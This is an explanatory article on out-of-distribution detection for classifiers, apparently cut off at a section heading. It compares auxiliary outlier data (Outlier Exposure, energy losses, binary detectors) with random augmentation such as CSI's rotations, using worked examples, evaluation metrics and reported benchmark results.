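# Auxiliary outlier data or random augmentation for out-of-distribution detection: coverage, detection quality and cost

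## The detection problem and the two sources of training outliers

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning model has no sound basis for handling. It matters most for classifiers, because they assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even inputs that belong to none of them. For example, a model trained to distinguish certain skin lesions and used in a clinic will eventually receive a photograph of some other skin condition. Its operators would want it to flag that photograph for a doctor rather than return a diagnosis.

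One family of methods trains the classifier on examples of outliers. Developers can collect real images or texts from elsewhere, or create outliers by randomly transforming the training data they already have. The two sources require different resources and prepare the classifier for different kinds of outliers.

Inputs from the same source and the same classes as the labelled training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier work lacked a formal definition and gave one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers. They define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. In practice, benchmarks use a simpler test and count an image as OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes.

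A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will answer "cat" or "dog" when given a blurred photograph of a dog, a photograph of a fox or a scanned page of text.

### Why a classifier can be confident on an unfamiliar input

A neural classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing by the total:

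p(dog) = e^(dog logit) / (e^(dog logit) + e^(cat logit))

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Logits of 8 for dog and 4 for cat give a dog probability of 98%, and so do logits of −2 and −6. A fox that matches the dog features poorly and the cat features even worse can therefore get the same dog probability as a typical Labrador.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes softmax confidence as a relative score because the probabilities must sum to one across the known classes, even when none of those classes fits the input. The exponential adds to the problem, since a small change in a logit can produce a large change in probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a handwritten-digit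 classifier given random noise assigned its top class an average probability of 91%.

Ordinary training does little to correct this. A cat-and-dog classifier needs to learn only the features that separate cats from dogs, and training doesn't reward it for learning what cats and dogs have in common that airplanes lack. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a model may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has one of those separating features.

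Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of its prediction when an input is scaled up far enough in almost any direction, under a mild condition on the network's weights. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative values and pass positive values through unchanged. It divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits grow at different constant rates, so one class's lead over the others increases without limit and its probability approaches 100%. The proof does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum,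 but it removes any general reason to expect low confidence far from the training data. The behaviour is also specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose units respond to closeness to stored points, drift towards equal probabilities instead.

### From a score to a detector

A detector gives each input a score and compares it with a threshold. If a higher score means a more unusual input, the detector flags every input at or above the threshold as OOD and accepts the classifier's prediction for the rest. The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is based on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. The MSP is misleading as a literal probability, but it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID ones, so a detector can treat a low MSP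 as a sign that an input is OOD.

The MSP can miss an outlier or flag a normal input. The fox with a score of 98% is accepted as a dog, while a real dog half hidden behind a sofa might score 55% and be flagged as an outlier. Li and colleagues attribute both errors to using the MSP, which measures uncertainty about which known label is right, to judge whether any known label is right.

Suppose someone tests the cat-and-dog classifier on twenty ID photographs and twenty OOD pictures and gets these invented scores:

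| MSP | ID pictures | OOD pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

With the threshold at 0.75, the detector accepts nineteen of the cat and dog pictures and flags eighteen of the OOD pictures. Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also causes more false alarms.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input ranks as more unusual than a randomly chosen ID input. Here the OOD picture has the lower MSP in 369 of the 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. Tied scores count as half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC is the same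 whether ID or OOD is the "positive" class, provided the sign of the score changes too.

FPR95 depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positive class, and lower is better. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD as positive. On the scores above, the detector must then catch nineteen of the twenty OOD pictures, so it flags everything at 0.85 or below. This also flags five of the twenty cats and dogs, so FPR95 is 25% and measures false alarms. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) treats ID as positive. The detector must then accept nineteen of the twenty cats and dogs, so it accepts everything at 0.80 or above. This also accepts two of the twenty OOD pictures,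 so FPR95 is 10% and measures missed outliers.

Both calculations use the same scores. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) warns that they produce two different metrics with the same name, and that some papers leave unstated which one they report. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found papers that cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) takes ID as positive, so recent work has not settled on the 2018 Outlier Exposure paper's choice either. FPR95 values from different papers can be compared only after checking that the papers use the same definition.

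The choice of positive class also affects the threshold. If ID is positive, the threshold depends only on the cats and dogs, so a developer could set it before seeing any outliers. If OOD is positive, it depends on the outliers in the test set and changes between test sets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to tailoring thresholds to each test set because a deployed system has to use a single threshold for every input.

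### New classes and new conditions

The fox and the blurred dog are both unlike the training photographs, and they call for opposite responses. The fox shows a semantic shift: what the picture shows has changed, to a class absent from training. The blurred dog shows a covariate shift: the picture looks different and the class is the same. ("Covariates" is the statistician's word for input features.)

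Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, divide an image's attributes into two groups. Semantic attributes determine the class, and for a dog might include the shape of the muzzle and ears. Covariate attributes, such as focus, lighting or background, can vary without changing the class. A semantic shift is a change in the distribution of semantic attributes between training and use, and a covariate shift is the same kind of change in covariate attributes. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out the more usual notation, in which a covariate shift changes P(X), the distribution of inputs, but not P(Y|X), the relation of labels to inputs. A semantic shift changes P(Y|X).

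Real pictures often show both kinds of shift at once. The page of text, for example, has an unfamiliar class and an unfamiliar look. A fox photographed in the same gardens and with the same camera as the dogs is close to a pure semantic shift.

Researchers disagree about whether a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD at all. According to the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), some researchers reserve the term for new classes, while others extend it to changes of style or context. Tamang and colleagues count a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID because "dog" is still the right answer. Most benchmarks of new-class detection use this narrower definition of OOD, but it has a sensible limit. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats photographs of skin lesions with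 ink marks as OOD because the marks make the classifier less reliable, even though the lesion is still either benign or malignant. A dog so blurred that nobody could recognise it should likewise count as OOD, and a detector would be correct to reject it.

Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near-OOD and far-OOD. The fox is near-OOD because it has fur, four legs and a dog's general build, while the page of text is far-OOD. For a classifier of ten kinds of object and animal, Zhang and colleagues put photographs of other objects in the near group, and digits, textures and scenery in the far group. With a thousand classes, they found that they could no longer group the test sets clearly by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them and called the harder ones near-OOD.

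Outliers that resemble the in-distribution data are usually harder to detect, but not always. Anthony and colleagues found that a common detection method detected red ink on skin photographs more reliably than black ink, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesions. They also note that papers define "near" and "far" outliers in significantly different ways.

### Where training outliers come from

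Auxiliary outliers are real examples from another source, without task labels. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a developer might download a large and varied set of web photographs and remove the cats and dogs. Hendrycks and colleagues named this approach Outlier Exposure (OE). While the classifier learns its normal task, it also learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes on these extra images. The developer does not need to know which outliers will appear later, but hopes that a model trained to be unconfident on buildings, bicycles and birds will also be unconfident on a fox. In a fair test, the auxiliary set must not overlap with the test outliers. If foxes are in both, the detector is doing ordinary classification with foxes as an unnamed extra class.

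Random augmentation applies a transformation with randomly drawn settings, such as a crop, a rotation or added noise, to the training data. *CSI* (2020), a method for detecting novel inputs, draws the area of each crop uniformly between 8% and 100% of the image. Most developers use augmentations that preserve the label, so a slightly cropped dog is still labelled "dog" and the classifier learns from more varied dogs. An augmentation meant to produce outliers changes the image so much that it no longer counts as a dog. Hein and colleagues made half of their outliers by randomly permuting the pixels of training images, which keeps a dog's colours but destroys its shape. They made the other half from pure noise, then smoothed both kinds. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists noise, corruptions, mixtures of classes and unrelated datasets as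 the usual stand-ins for OOD inputs, all used to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two meanings of coverage

Comparing the two sources by "covariate coverage", meaning how much of the possible variation in inputs each represents, conflates two properties that protect against different errors.

Outlier coverage is how much of the range of possible OOD inputs the training outliers represent. Good coverage helps the detector catch OOD inputs. For the cat-and-dog classifier, it would include examples informative about both foxes and pages of text, and the range of things that are neither cat nor dog has no obvious end. Wang and colleagues remark that finding auxiliary data that reflects the range of possible shifts is not straightforward for large image datasets.

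Familiar-class coverage is how much of the harmless variation within the known classes appears in the training data. It prevents false alarms on cats and dogs in new conditions, such as out of focus, at night or in a raincoat. Avoiding these false alarms is close to what researchers call OOD generalisation, the ability to keep classifying correctly when conditions change. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats generalisation and detection as different problems with very different methods. A deployed classifier has to do both, because it should not reject a blurred dog that it could have classified.

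Many tests cannot reveal a lack of coverage of the known classes. If every ID test photograph is as sharp as the training photographs, a detector can flag all blurred images as outliers without lowering its score. Full-spectrum detection adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side of the test, so the detector must accept a blurred image of a known class, such as a dog, and still reject an unknown class, such as a fox. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty to the shifted images, which confound the model.

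A source can be strong on one kind of coverage and weak on the other. The web photographs may contain thousands of things that are neither cat nor dog, which is good outlier coverage, but they contain no blurred dogs labelled "dog". They could even do harm if many of them are blurry while the cat and dog photographs are sharp, because blur then becomes a cue for "outlier". Label-preserving augmentation has the opposite strength and weakness, since random blurring supplies any number of blurred dogs but never turns a dog into a fox.

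Outlier-making augmentation is harder to categorise because its effect depends on which altered images the developer labels as outliers. A classifier can learn something about texture and noise from scrambled images of dogs, but very little about foxes. Labelling heavily blurred dogs as outliers extends outlier coverage slightly, but also makes the classifier less confident about blurred dogs it should recognise. Labelling the same images "dog" would improve familiar-class coverage instead.

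## How Outlier Exposure learns from unlabelled outliers

Outlier Exposure (OE) adds one term to a classifier's ordinary training loss to train it to assign equal probability to every class when the input is an outlier. This target is the same for every outlier, so the outliers need no labels.

### The objective

For a classifier that uses the MSP as its detection score, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise this quantity:

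loss = average over ID examples of [−ln p(correct class)] + λ × average over outliers of [H(U; p)]

Here p stands for the model's class probabilities, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the outliers count. H is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the model's output, which is the average of −ln p over all the classes:

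H(U; p) = −[ln p(1) + ln p(2) + … + ln p(K)] / K

H is lowest, at ln K, when the output is uniform, and it grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. Many recent papers, including *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), write the outlier term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Measured from the uniform distribution to the output, that divergence is H minus ln K, so its minimum is zero. Subtracting the constant ln K does not affect training.

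The outlier term can change with the detector. For a model that estimates the probability of a whole image rather than its class, Hendrycks and colleagues used a term that penalises the model unless it assigns outliers a lower probability than ID images by a set margin.

### One training step

Each training step uses a batch of labelled examples and outliers. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers per batch, following the original OE experiments. The network computes class probabilities for all 384 images. The total loss is the average task loss over the labelled images plus λ times the average outlier loss over the outliers.

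Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has a third class, rabbit, and the batch holds just one cat and one bicycle. The model gives the cat a probability of 0.8 for "cat". It gives the bicycle 0.90 for "cat" and 0.05 for each of the others. The bicycle's outlier loss is −(ln 0.90 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05) / 3, or about 2.03. With λ = 0.5, the total is about 1.24. If training made the bicycle's output uniform and left the cat's unchanged, the total would fall to 0.77:

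| | Bicycle at (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | Bicycle at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss on the cat, −ln 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Outlier loss on the bicycle | 2.03 | 1.10 |
| Total with λ = 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.77 |

Training reduces the total loss in many small steps. At each step, the program computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the total loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. For both kinds of example, the gradient at each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. For the bicycle, multiplying this difference by λ gives about (0.28, −0.14, −0.14), so the step pushes the "cat" logit down and the other two up. The push weakens as the output probabilities become more even and stops when they are uniform.

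For the cat, the gradient step raises the "cat" logit instead. The gradient is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) if the remaining probability is split evenly between the other two classes. Because the same weights produce both outputs, the two updates partly cancel wherever the network responds to cats and bicycles alike. The loss can fall on both only if the network learns to rely on features that cats have and bicycles lack, which ordinary training does not reward.

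### What the trained model's confidence means

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what an ideal model would output after this training. Let q be the probability that an input came from the ID data and not from the auxiliary outliers. The ideal output for each class is

q × (the class probability if the input is ID) + (1 − q) × 1/K

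An input that is certainly ID gets ordinary class probabilities, and one that is certainly an outlier gets 1/K for each class. When the input could be either, the output is an average of the two, weighted by the probability of each case. Suppose there are three classes, and a picture has a 20% chance of being ID and would have a 0.90 probability of being a cat if it were. The model then gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 0.45.

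The MSP after OE therefore depends on both whether the input is familiar and whether its class is clear. For example, a picture of a dog half hidden behind a sofa is certainly ID, but its class probabilities might be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its MSP would then be 0.40, so the detector would rank it as more unusual than the picture that is probably an outlier. OE reduces the softmax problem described in the previous section but does not remove it.

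Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that the uniform target limits how far training can separate ID inputs from outliers, because it erases an outlier's resemblance to particular known classes. In their example, the known classes are cat, dog and truck, and the outlier is a school bus. The bus resembles a truck, but the uniform target treats it as equally unlike all three classes. Their method replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the model's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a learned number, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 2 would turn a prediction of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) into a target of about (0.68, 0.16, 0.16). Compared with OE, the method lowered FPR95 by 9.11% on far-OOD images for a 100-class classifier, but by only 0.64% on near-OOD images.

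### The 2018 experiments

In most of their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a classifier normally, then fine-tuned a copy with OE for 10 passes through the ID training set. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, low enough to have a negligible effect on classification accuracy. They chose these values using separate validation outliers, made from random noise and distorted training images, so that no test outlier influenced the settings.

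The researchers also kept the auxiliary outliers separate from the test outliers. Two of the ID datasets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For both, they took the auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appeared in CIFAR. The test outliers included noise, textures, house numbers and scenes. The 2018 paper defines auxiliary and test outliers as disjoint, although *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes standard OE as allowing some overlap. The time-series benchmark keeps the two separate by drawing them from different groups of datasets.

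OE raised the average AUROC in every classification task:

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | AUROC, MSP alone | AUROC, MSP after OE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of object) | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text by topic) | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7 | 97.7 |

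On CIFAR-10, FPR95 (here the rate of false alarms) fell from 34.9% to 9.5%.

The averages include artificial test images such as random noise, on which OE helped a great deal. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 are of this kind, and averaging only the other five gives a smaller rise in AUROC, from 73.1 to 83.5. When the test outliers came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-100, AUROC rose only from 75.4 to 75.7. For a scene classifier tested on unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 61.5 to 63.1. Training on a large, varied set of outliers did not guarantee better detection of the outliers closest to the known classes.

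Hendrycks and colleagues used fine-tuning to save time. When they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with OE from the start, FPR95 fell further, to 6.15%. Its classification error was 4.26%, against 5.16% for the normally trained network and 5.27% for the fine-tuned one. On CIFAR-100, they cut FPR95 from 38.5% to 33.3% without further training by replacing the MSP with H(U; p), a score that uses the whole output and matches the OE training objective.

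### The case for real outliers

OE works on unseen outliers only if the network learns something more general than how to recognise the auxiliary set. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that real data makes this more likely, because a classifier can separate clean photographs from artificially noisy ones by detecting the noise, without learning anything about objects. Similarly, Bitterwolf and colleagues see little reason to expect a network trained to tell certain classes of photograph from random pixels to learn much about photographs of other classes. A photograph of a bicycle has similar lighting, edges and textures to a photograph of a cat, so the network has to use other differences to separate them.

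Real data can still contain shortcuts. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to be more like the ID text. Without that step, the network could satisfy the training objective by using easy cues to where a text came from, and still be a weak detector.

Variety also helps, because no single cue separates cats from everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved as they added more kinds of outlier. Large collections provide this variety without task labels.

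The best evidence that the cues transfer comes from a house-number classifier whose auxiliary outliers were ordinary web photographs. OE raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 96.4 to 99.8, and for detecting photographed letters and other characters from 97.9 to almost 100, although neither kind of image looks much like the auxiliary photographs. The classifier already detected both well without OE, so these results show that the cues can transfer, but not how well they would transfer on harder tasks.

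### Training on energy instead of probability

Later researchers have mostly extended OE in two ways, according to Shen and colleagues: by improving the outliers or by changing the loss. The energy-based method of Liu and colleagues changes the loss. It uses a score called energy, computed from the logits before the softmax:

energy = −ln(e^(logit 1) + e^(logit 2) + … + e^(logit K))

Energy keeps information that the softmax discards. In the previous section, logits of 8 and 4 gave the same probabilities as logits of −2 and −6, but the first pair has an energy of about −8.0 and the second about 2.0. Low energy means that at least one class has a high logit, so the detector treats high energy as a sign of an outlier.

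The method fine-tunes the classifier with the usual task loss plus λ times two penalties:

[max(0, energy of ID example − m_in)]² + [max(0, m_out − energy of outlier)]²

The first penalty applies only to ID examples with energy above a limit, m_in, and the second only to outliers with energy below a limit, m_out. Each penalty is the squared distance from the limit. For CIFAR-10, the best values were −23 for m_in and −5 for m_out. An ID image with an energy of −20 is 3 above its limit, so its penalty is 9. An outlier with an energy of −9 is 4 below its limit, so its penalty is 16. Liu and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.1, so these two penalties together add 2.5 to the loss.

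OE's outlier term acts only on the differences between logits, whereas these energy penalties act on their overall level. In theory, this separates classification from outlier detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that an ideal energy-trained model has the same class probabilities as an ordinary classifier, while its energy depends only on how likely the input is to be ID.

Liu and colleagues reported that their energy method improved greatly on OE across six test sets, lowering FPR95 from 8.53% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.10% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. They count ID as positive, so these figures are rates of missed outliers and cannot be compared directly with those from 2018. They fine-tuned each model only once. Bitterwolf and colleagues used different auxiliary and test images and found no such advantage. Average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 15.2% for OE and 18.6% for the energy method,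 and on CIFAR-100 the two were within a percentage point of each other. The energy-trained CIFAR-100 classifier was also less accurate, at 73.5% against 77.2%.

### Classifying normal data against outliers

A more direct method is to train a binary classifier to distinguish normal inputs from outliers. If s is the model's probability that an input is normal, the loss is −ln s for a normal example and −ln(1 − s) for an outlier. This method needs no class labels, even for the normal data, so it suits anomaly detection, where the normal images may not be divided into classes.

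No sample of outliers can represent everything abnormal, so a boundary that separates dogs from some web photographs might run anywhere in the regions those photographs leave empty. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested whether this matters in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They treated one class of a dataset as normal and the other classes as anomalies, which they left out of training. The plain binary classifier still reached an average AUROC of 96.1 on CIFAR-10 and 97.7 on 30 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. On ImageNet, about 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier result.

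They compared the plain classifier with a model built to meet the objection. That model maps each input to a point and sets the probability of being normal to e^(−d²), where d is the point's distance from a fixed centre. Normal examples gather around the centre, and anything far away counts as abnormal, even where there were no training outliers. This model did better when training outliers were very scarce, but the plain classifier overtook it at about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet.

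The objection holds when the outliers have little to do with the task. The binary classifier trained against random web photographs scored only about 66 at detecting defects in photographs of manufactured goods such as screws and bottles, and adding more web photographs hardly helped. A classifier can learn to distinguish screws from unrelated objects without learning to detect a damaged thread.

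A binary detector can also share a network with an ordinary classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two together, with one extra output for "ID or outlier". On CIFAR-10, this lowered the binary detector's average FPR95 from 23.5% in a separate network to 19.6%. Combining its output with the classifier's class probabilities lowered it further, to about 16%, close to OE's 15.2%. The class probabilities helped most when the outliers were CIFAR-100 images. The binary detector alone missed 77.5% of these, while the combination missed about 59%.

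Another option is to add "outlier" as one more class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, notes that adding a class disrupts the features of a trained classifier, so the study restarted from a general-purpose network. OE adds no class and can fine-tune the existing classifier.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training on outliers mattered far more than the choice of loss. Across five combinations of datasets, average FPR95 was between about 18% and 20% for OE, the binary detector, the extra class and their combinations, against 61% for a classifier trained without outliers.

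### Outliers for language models

A language model that summarises or translates has no short list of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted OE to small language models by training them to assign equal probability to every possible next word in outlier text. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small detector on its internal representations.

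The model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Earlier detectors averaged the embeddings of a text and measured how far that average lay from the training texts. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. For example, if normal texts have two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unusual texts have tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns several weighted averages, each giving more weight to tokens whose embeddings point in a particular direction, and compares each one with the same weighted average computed over all the training texts together. The sum of the squared differences is the text's distance, d².

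The detector can learn from ID texts alone by making their distances small. If auxiliary texts are available, it uses the formula from Liznerski and colleagues' distance-based model, with e^(−d²) as the probability that a text at distance d is ID. An ID text adds d² to the loss, and an auxiliary text adds −λ ln(1 − e^(−d²)). With λ = 1, an auxiliary text adds about 2.35 to the loss at d² = 0.1 but only 0.05 at d² = 3, so training pushes auxiliary texts away from the ID texts.

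Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises BBC news articles, using general web text as the auxiliary data. The test outliers were other news articles, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. With no auxiliary texts, the average AUROC was 98.91, and the detector missed 4.67% of outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID texts. Both figures improved as they added auxiliary texts, reaching 99.94 and 0.11% with 10,000. Eight auxiliary texts were enough for near-perfect detection of the Reddit posts and dialogues. The extra examples mattered more for news from other publishers, which is closer to the ID articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share missed fell from 12.88% with no auxiliary texts to 0.05% with 10,000.

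English-to-French translation left more room for improvement, but the results varied more by type of text. With 100,000 auxiliary sentences from the web, average AUROC rose from 74.81 to 88.31. It rose from 78.49 to 97.98 on text from the Koran but fell from 63.23 to 60.30 on legal text. On medical text, AUROC rose slightly, but the share of outliers missed at the 95% threshold also rose, from 62% to 80%. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary data shapes the boundary between ID and OOD, so it may be in the wrong place if the outliers encountered in use are of a different kind.

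## How random augmentation turns training data into outliers

Outlier Exposure needs a second dataset. A developer without one can transform the training images until they no longer belong to their classes, then use them as outliers to train the detector. Choosing suitable transformations is difficult because the same operation can turn one image into an outlier and leave another looking normal.

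### One operation, two uses

Rotating a training image can turn it into an outlier or preserve its label, depending on what it shows. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* that a car may look out of place in a rotated photograph, while a bottle may still look normal. A round bottle photographed from above looks the same at every angle of rotation, so using rotated copies as outliers would give the network nearly identical images with opposite labels.

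Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, tested several operations in both roles while training an image generator. Their system pairs a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. For each operation, the researchers either added the transformed CIFAR-10 photographs to the real images or gave them to the discriminator as extra fakes. They then measured how much the generated images differed from real ones, using a score called FID, for which lower is better:

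| Operation | FID, transformed images counted as real | FID, transformed images counted as fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 18.6 |
| Horizontal flip | 16.7 | 124.3 |
| Random crop | 20.0 | 15.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.4 | 18.7 |
| Jigsaw (shuffled patches) | 98.1 | 12.6 |

A mirror image of a dog is as plausible as the original, so counting flipped images as fake made the generator much worse. Counting jigsaw images as fake improved it. These scores measure the quality of generated images, not outlier detection, but they show how much it can hurt a model to treat an augmentation as fake when it should count as real, or the reverse.

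### CSI: separating an image from rotated copies of itself

*CSI*, which Jihoon Tack and colleagues published in 2020, uses both kinds of augmentation at once. It builds on SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images by comparing them. SimCLR makes two versions of each photograph with random crops, flips and colour changes, and a network turns each version into an embedding. Training pulls the two versions of one photograph together and pushes versions of different photographs apart. For each version, the loss is

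−ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + sum of e^(s/τ) over all the versions to push away) ]

s₊ is the cosine similarity between the two matching versions, and s is the similarity to a non-matching version. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ, which is 0.5 in CSI, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

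CSI puts each photograph into the training batch four times, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and treats the four versions as different photographs. Training still moves the representations of two crops of an upright dog closer together, but it now moves the representations of the upright dog and the same dog on its side further apart.

Suppose a crop of an upright dog has a similarity of 0.9 to its matching crop, 0.7 to the sideways copy and 0.3 to a different dog. If these are the only other images, the loss is about 0.68. Reducing the similarity to the sideways copy to zero lowers the loss to 0.38. If rotation were one of the label-preserving augmentations, as in some uses of SimCLR, training would instead make the representations of the two orientations more similar.

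CSI also has an extra layer that learns to predict how an image was rotated, and this prediction loss has the same weight as the contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10, with one class as normal and the other nine as outliers, plain SimCLR reached an average AUROC of 87.9. Separating the rotations raised this to 91.6, and adding the prediction task raised it to 94.3. Predicting rotations without the contrastive loss gave 88.6.

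CSI scores a new picture in five steps:

1. Rotate the picture into each of the four orientations.
2. In each orientation, find the most similar training image that has had the same rotation, and multiply the similarity by the length of the new picture's embedding.
3. Take the extra layer's logit for the correct rotation.
4. Divide each of these values by its average over the training images, so that no orientation dominates, and add them up.
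5. Repeat with different random crops and average the totals.

A high total means that the picture is likely ID. Embedding length helps because training tends to give ID images longer embeddings than outliers. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive part of the score reached an AUROC of 90.1 with similarity alone, 92.7 with length alone, and 93.3 with both.

None of the training images is a real outlier, so the method relies on the network learning features that also distinguish unfamiliar objects. For example, features that capture where a dog's head and legs usually are help the network recognise a sideways dog. A picture of a ship should match those features poorly, so its orientation should be harder to predict.

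CSI averaged an AUROC of 94.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.1 for the best earlier method that used no external outliers. However, it detected some outliers better than others. A detector trained on cats had an AUROC of 91.9 against aeroplanes but only 67.0 against dogs.

For a classifier with labels, CSI combines each class with each of four rotations, so a cat-and-dog classifier would train on eight labels, such as "dog, 90°". Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this raised classification accuracy from 93.0% to 94.8% and the AUROC against CIFAR-100 images from 85.8 to 90.5, using the MSP as the score. Contrastive training with labels but without the rotations achieved a little under half of the accuracy gain (reaching 93.8%) and more than half of the AUROC gain (reaching 88.6).

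### Choosing a transformation

Tack and colleagues choose transformations by a measure they call OOD-ness. They train a plain SimCLR detector, apply a transformation to the normal images, and measure the AUROC with which the detector separates the transformed images from the originals. They use the transformation with the highest AUROC, which a developer can find without any real outliers.

They compared this measure with the effect of each transformation on detection. The last two columns give AUROC on CIFAR-10, where plain SimCLR scores 87.9:

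| Transformation | OOD-ness | Used as label-preserving | Used to make outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled patches | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout (a blanked patch) | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter (outlines only) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

The rule picked out the best two transformations but did not rank the rest reliably. Cutout had higher OOD-ness than blur or noise, yet helped less. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffled patches added less than 0.4 points.

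The best augmentation also depended on the dataset. On photographs of textures, which look much the same when rotated, CSI with rotation did worse than plain SimCLR, but CSI with Gaussian noise did better.

Tack and colleagues also tried real images from outside the training set as outliers, and detection got worse. They attribute this to the contrastive loss, which also pushes the outliers away from each other, though detection does not require this. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether rotated images are better outliers than collected ones under a loss designed for collected outliers.

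### Shuffled, mixed and corrupted images

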